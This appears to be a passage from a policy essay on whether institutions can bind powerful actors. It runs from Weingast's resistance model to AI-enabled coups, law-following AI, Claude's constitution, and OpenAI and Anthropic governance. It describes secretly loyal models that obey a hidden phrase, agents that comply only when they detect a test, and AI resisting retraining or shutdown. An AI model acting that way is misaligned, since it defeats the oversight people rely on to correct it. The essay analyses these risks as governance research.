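A developer, its auditor and the consultant who certifies the auditor could monitor one another closely. But if all of them depend on the developer's revenue, they may still have no reason to report what they see.

### Citizens who resist together

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, identified citizens as the final enforcers and treated their policing of officials as a coordination problem. In his model, a sovereign needs the support of at least one of two groups of citizens, so the groups can remove him only by resisting together.

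The payoffs below are illustrative, not Weingast's own. If the sovereign robs a group, the group loses 3 and he gains 3. A group that resists loses 1, whether or not the resistance succeeds. If both groups resist, the sovereign loses his office and what he took.

| What happens | Sovereign | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| He robs nobody | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| He robs A, and neither group resists | 5 | 5 | 8 |
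| He robs A, and only A resists | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| He robs A, and only B resists | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| He robs A, and both resist | 0 | 7 | 7 |

If the groups play this game once, B stays home because it gets 8 by doing nothing and 7 by helping A. A expects this and submits. The sovereign therefore robs A and gets 5 instead of 2, even though the two groups together could have stopped him.

Repetition gives B a reason to help. Suppose that if B abandons A now, the groups never cooperate again, and the sovereign robs one of them every year afterward. Let p be the chance that he robs B in any given year, and suppose B values each year's payoff at 0.9 times the previous year's. B then loses 3p a year on average, which has a present value of 27p. Helping lowers B's payoff by 1 today, so B helps if p is above about 4%. When both groups reason this way, the sovereign expects to lose his office if he robs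 either group, so he robs neither.

A written rule can help the groups act at the same time. If the sovereign imposes a new tax, A may consider it robbery while B considers it ordinary government. Let r be the chance that B joins A's resistance. A gets 4 + 3r on average if it resists and 5 if it submits, so it resists only when r is above one-third. A constitution that forbids taxes without Parliament's consent works if it leads A to expect that B will probably treat such a tax as a violation, even if the rule does not directly deter the sovereign.

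Weingast applied this account to England's Glorious Revolution. James II first moved against the Whigs while the Tories stood by. When he turned on the Tories too, the two parties joined to remove him. The Declaration of Rights then listed acts that both would regard as breaches. The Declaration had force because the groups that might have to resist a breach had just agreed on it.

The sovereign's best response is to divide the groups. In the example, he could give B 1 of the 3 he takes from A each time. B would then help A only if it thought its chance of being the victim was above about 31%, and a favored group may never believe that. Ambiguous rules have a similar effect, because they let B tell itself that no rule has been broken.

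A court can act as a "fire alarm" by announcing that a violation has occurred, which makes it easier for people to respond together. Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, argues that this account has a major limitation. The account explains why the public would defend a court against self-serving officials, but much of modern constitutional law protects minorities from majorities. A majority has little reason to respond when a court announces that the majority itself has committed a violation.

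### Rulers who expect to lose office

The insurance account of courts extends de Figueiredo's reasoning about parties that alternate in power. A party in power accepts judicial limits so that its rivals will face them later. Ginsburg developed this idea in *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003), which compares constitutional courts in Korea, Mongolia and Taiwan. Politicians unsure of winning the next election had more reason to design a strong court.

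Suppose the governing party loses 4 each term because a court blocks its policies, but the same court protects it from a loss of 10 in each term it spends in opposition. If the party destroys the court, it gains 4 now and in every later term it governs, but loses 10 in every term its rivals govern. If it values each term at 0.8 times the one before, destroying the court benefits it only if its chance of winning each later election is above about 64%. For a less patient party, which values each term at half the one before, the threshold is about 43%.

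In *When the Devil Turns* (2003), Stephenson set out similar conditions. Politics must be competitive, parties must be forward-looking and wary of risk, and the courts must be moderate enough for both sides to tolerate. American history gives some support to the first condition. Levinson recounts that a fairly secure Republican majority attacked the Supreme Court during Reconstruction, as did a fairly secure Democratic majority during the New Deal. But some Democrats opposed Franklin Roosevelt's 1937 plan to add justices to the Court. Senator Henry Ashurst said that even Roosevelt's supporters feared a future president would enlarge the Court to suppress free speech.

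An independent court is useful to a ruler as insurance only while he expects that he might lose power. A leader planning to cancel the next election gains nothing from a court that protects the opposition, and he will probably attack the court before he announces the plan.

### Why would enforcement be more credible than the promise?

Even where these mechanisms work, they leave a puzzle that Levinson considers fundamental. Suppose a government cannot credibly promise to repay its debts, so it sets up an independent court to make it pay. If the government is strong enough to ignore its creditors, it is presumably strong enough to ignore the court. Levinson quotes Stephenson, who asks why "people with money and guns ever submit to people armed only with gavels."

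Madison's design has the same gap. He dismissed written rights as "parchment barriers" but did not explain why written rules about senates and vetoes should be any stronger. According to Levinson, the design works only if officials' interests match the constitution's rules and the arrangements that give those officials power are themselves stable.

Modern social science often makes the same omission. The economists Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites grant the vote because poor citizens will not believe a mere promise of redistribution, which the elites could retract once the crowds disperse. Levinson asks why citizens too weak to defend redistribution would later be strong enough to defend their vote.

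His own answer is that institutions can build support that single policies lack. Political actors judge a court partly by its rulings as a whole. Suppose a party expects to gain 3 from each of six rulings and lose 4 from each of four others. It would like to defy the court on those four, but if it must either keep the court or lose it, keeping it brings a net gain of 2. Courts can also settle disputes that nobody wants to continue, as the US Supreme Court did with the presidential election of 2000.

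Support can grow as people adapt to an institution. Lawyers spend years learning to work through courts and do not want that skill to lose its value. In the 1960s, the Supreme Court required legislative districts to have equal populations, and politicians whose seats were at risk attacked the decision. But the new members elected from the redrawn districts had a strong interest in keeping them. Opposition can also grow, as when the Court's 1973 abortion decision helped create a powerful movement against it.

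This answer implies that a new enforcer is especially vulnerable. When Jefferson took office in 1801, the Federalists he had defeated still held the courts. His party in Congress repealed their Judiciary Act of 1801, began impeaching Federalist judges and intimidated the Supreme Court. A new AI regulator would have little of the accumulated support that protects an old court.

Chafetz, in *The Political Animal and the Ethics of Constitutional Commitment*, replies that Levinson leaves out political morality: some people obey a constitution because they think they ought to accept the community's judgment about the public good. That may well be true, and Hurwicz's intervenors are people of this kind, but it means that part of the structure still depends on office-holders' motives. Hadfield and Weingast (2014) argue in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* that the rule of law requires more than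 a government able to enforce its rules, citing two decades of largely failed attempts to build it in poor and transition countries.

### What if a ruler needs fewer people?

In all these accounts, the final check on a ruler is the many people whose cooperation the ruler needs, such as voters, soldiers and officials. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this check.

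"AI-Enabled Coups: How a Small Group Could Use AI to Seize Power" describes three dangers. A head of state or a chief executive could openly deploy AI systems that are loyal to that leader instead of to the law. Someone could secretly train a system to be loyal to them, so that it seems to serve the public until a coup begins. A small group could also have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion or hacking.

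Suppose a coup needs ten commanders, and each would obey an illegal order with probability 0.7. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is about 3%. If ten copies of one AI system replace them, with the same probability of obeying, the chance is 70%, because the copies all decide alike. A leader who can test different versions in private and choose an obedient one can raise that chance close to 100%. Real commanders do not decide independently, since each watches what the others do, but a leader cannot test their obedience in private as easily.

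AI also changes the payoffs in the game of the sovereign and the two groups. Let h be the chance that the sovereign's AI forces would defeat the groups if they resisted together. Robbing A gives him 5h on average, compared with 2 for leaving both groups alone, so he gains by trying once h is above 40%. If A were sure of B's help, it would resist until h reached about 67%. Between 40% and 67%, a fight is likely. Above 67%, A submits no matter how clear the constitution is or how sure A is of B's support.

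The insurance account also weakens, because a ruler who can govern without other people's cooperation is less afraid of losing office and so has less need for a court that protects people who have lost it.

The danger depends on capabilities that may arrive at different times. Officials do much of their work at computers, but replacing an army would require machines that can patrol streets and that someone can build, repair and supply. *Mythos and AI-Enabled Coups*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a small group may not need overwhelming force. It predicts that AI with hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's Claude Mythos will spread, so a few people could disrupt critical infrastructure at a well-chosen moment. But a group that turns off the electricity still has to persuade people to obey it afterwards, and its opponents may have similar tools by then.

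### AI that follows the law

Training AI to refuse illegal orders could preserve some of this check. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving legal duties to AI agents that can perform computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. The agents would not become legal persons, so they would not have the full rights of a person or company.

O'Keefe's earlier essay *Law-Following AI 1* described a law-following AI as a system that rigorously complies with a defined set of human rules, interpreting them with the methods lawyers use. The system would assume that the rules apply to it as they would to a human, and would obey them whether or not its user wanted it to. In reply to a critic, O'Keefe stressed that the set need not include every law, since he thought including them all would be hard and unnecessary.

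The case for requiring AI agents to obey the law is strongest in government work. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that a government should verify that agents will obey the law, even when told to break it, before giving them public power. An agent that processes tax records could then refuse to search them for a president's enemies, as a conscientious official would.

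The proposal does not remove the regress, because a law-following agent depends on whoever makes and interprets the law. A ruler who controls the legislature can make his seizure of power legal, and one who controls the courts can have his orders ruled lawful. A human soldier might still refuse an order he thinks is wrong. The agent would do so only if its developer had also trained it to refuse some lawful orders, and the developer would then have to choose which ones. Law-following AI is therefore most useful while independent courts still exist, and it may help them survive by refusing orders to defy their rulings.

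Law-following AI may also be hard to build. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, accepts that the law could find a place for such agents but doubts that training can reliably make them obey it, and warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law when it detects a test and breaks it when oversight weakens. O'Keefe and colleagues call their own account "only a first step". The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarize discussions among more than forty scholars without claiming a consensus.

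### Claude's constitution

Anthropic has already written a rule of this kind into *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behavior it wants from its Claude models and is used to train them. Under this rule, Claude must never help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy. The constitution's reasoning is close to that of Davidson et al., and Anthropic wants Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that can refuse.

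*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the California Law Review, quotes the passage in Claude's constitution that compares Claude to a soldier who will not fire on peaceful protesters. Claude should likewise refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". The constitution directs Claude to judge legitimacy by considering whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly.

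The constitution also gives Anthropic's official decision-making processes the final say over Claude's oversight. Anthropic bases this on its legal responsibility for the model, not on any special wisdom. But if those processes engage in extreme misconduct, or if someone steals the model or trains it without authorization, Claude should stop helping and become passive. Even then, it should not deceive people, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere, or resist retraining or shutdown.

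Claude is therefore allowed to refuse Anthropic's order, but not to stop Anthropic from replacing it with a version that would obey. Chief Justice Coke was in a similar position, because James I could dismiss him. Anthropic has a serious reason for the restriction. Training is imperfect, and a model with mistaken values might wrongly conclude that its makers were corrupt. If it could then resist correction, the people best placed to fix the mistake would be unable to do so. But the restriction also means that Claude's refusal protects the public from Anthropic only as long as Anthropic chooses not to replace the model.

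Anthropic says that it has internal mechanisms to prevent its own official channels from training or deploying Claude harmfully, and that it aims to strengthen them in ways that outsiders can trust. For now, the company appoints the people who run these mechanisms.

### Who could verify and enforce the training?

Outsiders can ask Claude to help plan a coup and see whether it refuses. A refusal is some evidence that it would not help, but a model with a hidden loyalty could refuse every stranger and obey one person who knows the right phrase. A model could also refuse because it recognized the test. Outsiders would also have to confirm that a ministry or army is running the same model they tested. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, and the company acknowledges that some of its specialized models do not fully fit it.

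Enforcement is weaker still. Anthropic can revise the constitution and expects to do so. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the constitution does not identify who is in charge of changes or who must approve them. He also thinks it is much too early to make it hard to amend, because it is at best a second draft on extremely difficult questions. Deception law might apply if Anthropic publicly described training that it had secretly abandoned. In a dispute over government use, a court has already ruled on restrictions trained into Claude, but a member of the public who only wants Anthropic to keep Claude's refusals would probably lack standing to sue.

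Some critics object that a model that refuses orders moves power to whoever trained it rather than dispersing that power. If a government comes to depend on Claude, Anthropic's view of legitimacy could determine which of the government's orders take effect, even though no voter chose Anthropic. A Lawfare essay asks where a company would get the power to confer constitutional authority.

The objection is partly right. Montesquieu distinguished the power to make a rule from the power to annul one, and a company whose model only refuses certain orders has only the second. Such a veto cannot by itself govern a country. But a company that can train a model to refuse can also train it to obey, and outsiders may be unable to tell which it has done. The power to train the model is therefore more dangerous than the power to refuse, and it exists even if the company publishes no constitution.

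Governments could supervise the trainers, but then someone would have to supervise the governments. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-Enabled Coups* pointed out that a cynical leader could use the fear of a coup as a pretext for installing allies to supervise or lead AI companies.

A government that buys models from several developers is safer than one that relies on a single supplier only if the law keeps the models' functions separate. Suppose three developers' models would each obey an illegal order with probability 0.7, independently of the others. If a coup needs all three, because one runs the police, another the army's logistics and the third the payroll, the chance that all three obey is about 34%. If any one of them could do the whole job, the chance that at least one obeys is about 97%.

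A legislature could also require the government to keep people in the jobs where the ability to refuse an order matters most, such as authorizing arrests or the use of force. These people would cost more and work more slowly than AI, so every government would be tempted to remove them. Their unions could go to court to prevent that, which an AI model could not do.

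## Can a company's charter bind its future leaders?

Larkfield's chief executive could move her testing promise from a blog post into the company's charter, where it would also apply to her successors. A charter can also specify who elects the directors and whose interests they must consider. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used such provisions to protect a public mission from commercial pressure, and both have rewritten them since 2025.

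### What each legal form can do

Both companies are incorporated in Delaware. Changing a Delaware company's charter ordinarily takes a board resolution and then a majority of the shareholders' votes, and the charter can require more. Companies usually state a broad purpose in their charters and seldom include operating rules as specific as Larkfield's testing requirement, because they would need a shareholder vote to correct a mistake.

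A public benefit corporation must name a public purpose in its charter. In Delaware, its directors must balance that purpose against the interests of shareholders and of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Directors satisfy this duty if they are well informed, have no conflict of interest, and make a decision that a sensible person could approve. If Larkfield's directors gave up six weeks of revenue to finish a test, shareholders would find it hard to punish them. But directors who skipped the test after weighing both sides would have almost as strong a defense.

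The law also limits who can sue over this duty. Members of the public cannot, even if the company exists for their benefit. Shareholders can sue only if they hold at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. For a company worth $1.1 trillion, listing on a stock exchange therefore lowers the minimum stake from $22 billion to $2 million. A foundation worried about AI safety could afford that, although it would still have to win under the lenient standard. A company can also give up its public benefit status. This once took two-thirds of the votes, but since 2020 an ordinary charter amendment has been enough.

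A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors must pursue its charitable purpose. If it controls a business, it can appoint and dismiss that business's directors. When a nonprofit's own directors neglect its purpose, the state attorney general can take them to court. A fellow director or a donor with a particular interest can sometimes sue too, but an ordinary citizen usually has no standing.

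A special class of shares gives its holder certain votes, such as the right to elect some of the directors, however little money the holder has invested. It need not contain any promise about safety. It can protect a mission from investors who would abandon it, but only while the holder still believes in the mission.

### Why OpenAI's board could not keep Altman out

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. Four years later, it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, capped investors' returns and left the nonprofit's board in control. The board's duty was to the mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, and OpenAI warned investors in writing that they might be wise to treat their money as a donation. Microsoft invested about $13 billion without getting a board seat.

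On November 17, 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Hardly anyone disputed their legal power to do so. Four days later, after pressure from employees and investors, Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

The directors controlled a legal entity, but the people who made it valuable could leave. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to go. If the board had refused to reinstate Altman, it would have kept control of a company with very few staff. Microsoft also had a license to OpenAI's technology and supplied its computing power, so the employees could have resumed much of their work there. They also had money at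 stake. Investors were preparing to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and might have withdrawn if the company fell apart.

Weingast's account of citizens who resist together helps explain how quickly this happened. A single engineer who resigned would have achieved little, but the letter showed each employee how many others were ready to leave, and Microsoft's offer made leaving much less risky. Weingast's model describes people coordinating against a ruler who breaks the rules, whereas OpenAI's employees coordinated against the board that was supposed to restrain their chief executive. The board also made itself hard to support by never explaining publicly exactly what Altman had done.

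The crisis did not directly test a safety promise. A later independent review found that trust between the board and Altman had broken down, and OpenAI reported that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal. Removing him may also have been a mistake. Still, if the board could not enforce a dismissal over its chief executive's candor, it would probably have had trouble enforcing one over an untested model, when employees stood to lose revenue from a delayed release.

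Larkfield's safety committee would be stronger if it could block a single release without replacing the chief executive. When a release is blocked, employees only have to wait for a test to finish, but after a dismissal they have to work for someone they did not choose. A committee that can use a limited power several times a year may also gain the kind of support that Levinson describes in long-established courts.

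### The 2025 restructuring

By the end of 2024, OpenAI was planning a conventional corporate structure in which its nonprofit would no longer control the business. In May 2025 it decided to keep the nonprofit in control, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Both had authority over charitable assets and could have sued to stop the change.

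In October 2025, OpenAI completed a revised restructuring that turned its business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of OpenAI Group's shares and kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, while Microsoft held about 27%. The restructuring also ended the caps on investors' returns, which OpenAI had announced in 2019 as a way of sharing extraordinary profits with humanity. OpenAI removed the caps through a lawful amendment.

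The attorneys general obtained several conditions in return for not opposing the plan. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than the usual balancing duty of a public benefit corporation. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, and can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not serve on the company's board. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before making significant changes to its governance.

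Officials whom OpenAI neither appoints nor pays can enforce these conditions. But an attorney general's staff cannot follow the testing of every model, so they depend on the committee to notice most problems. At the outset, every director of the foundation except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so the foundation's directors were largely overseeing themselves. OpenAI agreed that, within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including Kolter, would not be directors of the company. But the foundation's board chooses its own new members, so later directors could be less willing to resist the company.

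Turnover affects the outside enforcers too. Voters in both states elected attorneys general in November 2026. An official who did not negotiate the conditions may take less interest in them, but still inherits the written terms and the authority to act on them.

### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's original purpose in court. He had co-founded OpenAI, contributed $38 million and left its board in 2018. In 2024, he sued Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that they had turned a charity into a business for private gain. By then he had founded a competitor, xAI, and OpenAI's lawyers portrayed the case as an attempt to sabotage a rival.

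Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers used an advisory jury, whose findings did not bind her. On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. According to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), the cut-off dates for three claims were August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021, and the jurors decided that any harm to Musk occurred before those dates. The judge adopted their finding.

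As a result, neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI's leaders had made Musk a binding promise to keep it a nonprofit, or had broken one. Musk complained that he had lost on a "calendar technicality", which is roughly accurate but does not suggest that he would have won on the merits. NewsX's *Elon Musk Loses OpenAI Trial To Sam Altman* reported that he and his lawyer, Marc Toberoff, immediately announced an appeal. xAI's appeal, filed that summer, concerns a separate lawsuit about data-center trade secrets.

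Time limits on lawsuits favor a company that abandons a promise in small steps over one that breaks it all at once. Suppose Larkfield starts as a nonprofit, opens a commercial subsidiary in 2027, sells half of it in 2029 and abandons outside testing in 2031. If a donor sues in 2027, a court may tell her that she has not yet been harmed. If she waits until 2031, Larkfield can argue that the harm began with the subsidiary and that a three-year limit has expired. The limits are still useful, because memories fade and investors need to know whether a restructuring will stand.

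Musk at least had grounds for arguing that OpenAI had made promises to him, as a founder and large donor. Someone who had only used ChatGPT, or who feared the effects of a badly tested model, would have had a much weaker claim. An attorney general does not need to have given money, and California's has ten years to bring many cases about charitable assets. The 2025 conditions are therefore easier to enforce than what the founders told one another in 2015, provided the attorney general in office wants to enforce them.

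### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic filed the prospectus for its stock-market listing on October 26, 2026, amended it on November 2, and began trading on Nasdaq on November 19. The company and some existing shareholders sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion. This was the largest initial public offering on record, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At the offering price, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion counting shares that employees and others may still receive.

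The public bought Class A shares, which have one vote each. Two special shares outweigh them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, holds the only Class T share. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), this share generally lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors, currently four of seven. The share does not expire and carries no right to profits.

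The trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that it cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. It would have to persuade its directors to dismiss him or replace them with people who would. If the other three directors supported him, all four of the trust's directors would have to vote against him. If each had an independent 0.8 probability of doing so, the chance that all four would is only about 41%. The trust could improve those odds by replacing a reluctant director.

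The trust also has to keep its board seats filled. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that as of early October, before the listing, one of the trust's four seats had been empty since May. The trust's directors therefore held only three of the six occupied seats, and the chief executive could break a tie. For several months, the trust had not used its right to choose a majority of the board.

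Seven of Anthropic's co-founders, including chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei, control the only Class F share through a company called Founder LLC. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose. Each founder who remains in Founder LLC has one vote on how to use the share. If they cannot reach a majority, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes.

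The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before, and that the purpose was to insulate them from outside shareholders. The extra votes also separate the founders' voting power from their wealth. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, and Lichtenberg (2026) calculates in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that founders could give away 98% and still keep their say over the controlling vote.

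The Class F share can stop a hedge fund that wants faster releases from taking over the founders' board seats, but it does nothing to stop the founders from wanting faster releases themselves. Secure founders may still behave better than executives who fear for their jobs, because the founders expect to live with a damaged reputation for longer. But Amodei was already fairly secure when Anthropic weakened its pause pledge.

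The two special shares let the founders and the trust's directors block each other's changes to the charter. A Delaware company's board ordinarily has to approve an amendment before shareholders vote on it, so the founders need at least some of the trust's directors to agree, and those directors need the founders' votes. Removing Anthropic's public benefit status, for example, would normally require both, as long as the trust's directors use their own judgment rather than defer to the founders.

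### Who chooses the trustees?

According to Anthropic, the trustees elect their own successors and serve one-year terms. In October 2026, four of the five seats were filled. The chair was Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, who had joined in June; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, who joined in October.

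Because the trustees select their own members, the chief executive can't appoint the people who are supposed to oversee his board, but no outside body can correct a poor choice. Hamilton's objection to reappointing judges also applies here, since a trustee with a one-year term has to stay on good terms with the other trustees. If most of them grew close to management, they could decline to renew a critic.

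The public cannot readily force the trustees to do their job either. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said the company could enforce the trust's terms, as could groups of stockholders who had owned enough shares for long enough. The trust exists to restrain these same parties, so they have much more reason to complain if the trustees exceed their powers than if the trustees do too little.

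### Can the founders and employees overrule the trust?

Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees' votes come from a fifth class of stock, Class E, which Anthropic created for staff other than the co-founders. Mowshowitz says the employees' voting power is almost entirely proportional to the shares they have pledged to charity.

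The cover of the prospectus supports only part of this reading. It confirms that the founders have 50.1% of the general votes and that Class E holders may vote on "certain limited matters", but does not list those matters. It gives the trust the power to elect and remove a majority of the directors, so the founders could not defeat the trust in an ordinary shareholder vote. They and the employees would need a special procedure to change the trust's powers, and the cover does not describe that procedure. The word "generally" in its description of the trust's authority allows for exceptions, but the cover does not identify them.

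Earlier evidence makes such a procedure plausible. Before the trust gained its board majority, The Information reported that an unspecified supermajority of shareholders could modify the trust. Loops found no such override in the charter in force shortly before the listing, which required the trust's consent as well as a shareholder supermajority to convert the Class T share into ordinary stock. Loops therefore supposed that any way of dissolving the trust must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, an analysis of an earlier charter, similarly concluded that the company could not disempower the trust while the Class T share existed. The charter could protect the trust while the trust agreement allows an override, so these readings do not rule out Mowshowitz's claim, but it remains unproven.

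If he is right, the trust is weakest when it would matter most. In 2023, OpenAI's board lost because the chief executive and the employees united against it. At Anthropic, the same alliance would have had a lawful way to win. This arrangement has some merit, because trustees can make serious mistakes, and employees who have pledged shares to charity may care more about the mission than most investors do. But those employees work for the founders, so they are not an independent check on them.

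The trust's protection would depend heavily on the voting threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that changing the trust took 75% of the general votes. Investors could never reach that without the founders, because all other shareholders together have 49.9%. The founders would need only about half of those remaining votes, so their share would protect the trust from investors while making it easier for the founders to change it.

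### What happens as the founders leave?

Each remaining founder gains power as others leave. When Founder LLC has seven members, four can decide how to use the Class F share. With five members, three can decide, and with three members, two people could control a majority of the general votes in a company worth over a trillion dollars. The share disappears once there have been fewer than three founders for 90 days.

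It could take decades to reach that point. If each founder has a 5% chance of leaving in any year, independently of the others, the chance that fewer than three remain is about 10% after ten years and 51% after twenty. If the yearly chance of leaving is 10%, the chance after ten years is about 54%. Real departures may come in clusters, because a quarrel or a crisis can drive out several founders at once.

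Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone. The trust would still choose most of the board, and no single shareholder would hold more than half the votes any longer. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that the board will then divide into three groups of similar size with three-year terms. An investor who controlled every board election would need two annual votes to replace a majority of the directors. Even if someone who didn't share the mission acquired the Class T share, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

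The trust is supposed to outlast its creators, but the founders' departure could also make it easier for investors to weaken. In the example with a 75% threshold, the founders could block any such attempt. Once the Class F share had lapsed, public shareholders could reach 75% on their own, and according to Mowshowitz the employees' Class E shares would lapse at the same time. Whether investors could weaken the trust this way depends on the actual terms of the trust agreement.

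### The five questions applied

| Question | OpenAI since 2025 | Anthropic since its listing |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change the arrangement? | The board and shareholders, after notifying two attorneys general | The board and shareholders for the charter; possibly a supermajority for the trust |
| Who can see a breach? | The foundation's safety committee, and attorneys general who ask | Directors and trustees; investors see only public filings |
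| Who can act? | The foundation, attorneys general and qualifying shareholders | The trust, through its directors, and qualifying shareholders |
| What would a breach cost? | A halted release, directors' seats or a court order | Directors' seats or a court order |
| Who appoints these people? | The foundation's directors choose successors; voters choose attorneys general | Trustees choose successors; founders control the other board seats |

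OpenAI's arrangement has stronger outside enforcers, because two public officials can hold the company to specific conditions. Anthropic's trust is more clearly separate from management than OpenAI's foundation was in 2025, when nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. Neither arrangement lets members of the public see a model's test results or challenge its release.

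Most of these powers belong to offices, so they pass to new people when the holders leave. The main exception is the founders' share, which belongs to seven named people and ends when too few of them remain. In 2023, OpenAI employees' loyalty to Altman overcame the board's powers even though it had no legal standing. A new chief executive at either company would inherit the legal position but not necessarily the employees' loyalty, and so might be easier for a board to remove.

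On the day of Anthropic's listing, Dario Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and would remain under human control. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Its public shareholders could now sue over a false statement that misled them, but Anthropic already warned investors in its prospectus that its mission may lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities. This warning protects a chief executive who acts cautiously from investors who feel misled, but it doesn't require any chief executive to do so.

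Amodei's promise also leaves Anthropic to decide how much confidence is enough. A successor could repeat it word for word while accepting less evidence. The trustees would then have to notice that the standard had fallen and be willing to replace directors over it.

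## Which government rules on AI survive an election?

Most public law stays in force when a government loses an election, just as a company's charter stays in force when its founders leave. A rule lapses only if the new office-holders act against it or stop enforcing it. They can end some rules with a press release, but ending others takes years of bargaining in a legislature.

### What must a successor do?

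The table lists the main instruments of US policy, roughly from the easiest to undo to the hardest.

| Instrument | What a successor must do to undo it | Who can resist | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech or declaration | Say something else | Voters and allies, by complaining | The Bletchley Declaration of 2023 |
| Agency policy | Issue a new policy | Sometimes people who relied on the old one, in court | The mission of the US AI Safety Institute |
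| Executive order | Sign another order | Congress, by passing a law | Executive Order 14110 |
| Regulation | Publish a proposal, consider comments and give reasons | Anyone with standing, in court | The chip export rule of January 2025 |
| Statute | Pass a repeal and have the executive sign it | Either chamber, or the executive by veto | California's SB 53 |
| Treaty | Give the notice that the treaty requires | Other countries, by retaliating | The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI |

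Declarations are the least likely to survive an election. The United States joined the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023 under President Biden. Fifteen months later, under President Trump, it declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit.

The ranking has exceptions. In 2020, the Supreme Court stopped the first Trump administration from ending an agency policy that protected people from deportation if they had been brought to the country as children, because officials had not properly considered how many people relied on it. In 1983, the Court set aside the Reagan administration's repeal of a car safety regulation because the administration had not given adequate reasons for it.

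A new administration can also undo a regulation quickly. In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, his Commerce Department issued a rule limiting exports of advanced AI chips. Most of its requirements were due to start on May 15. On May 13, the department under Trump announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. Export controls are exempt from much of the usual procedure for making and repealing regulations, which made the rule easy to issue and to abandon.

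### How long do executive orders last?

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal officials on how to carry out the law. In *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, Thrower (2017) asked why some orders last longer than others. She used survival analysis, as Elkins and his co-authors did for constitutions, to study orders from 1937 to 2013. She estimated an order's risk of revocation each year from traits fixed at signing, such as its legal authority, and from conditions that change later, such as who is president.

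She found that presidents were more likely to revoke an order if they disagreed politically with the president who signed it. She also expected orders to last longer if the president signing them faced a Congress controlled by the other party, because such orders tend to be more moderate.

Lowande and Poznansky rechecked these results in *Executive Action that Lasts*. In their corrected and extended data, presidents revoked about 1,600 of some 6,500 orders, or roughly a quarter. The original data had credited 65 revocations to the wrong president. Fixing such errors left the results broadly similar, but adding or removing other variables could reverse the direction of most effects. The effect of disagreement between presidents held up best.

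The overall revocation rate is a poor guide to whether a controversial order will survive. One order Ronald Reagan signed in 1986 accounts for about 23% of the revocations in Thrower's data, and his White House described the revoked orders as obsolete or inactive. Good Authority, a political science website, reported that presidents reversed an annual average of 7.8% of orders after a change of party and 7.1% when the same party stayed in power. It suggested that the figures are close because most orders are routine.

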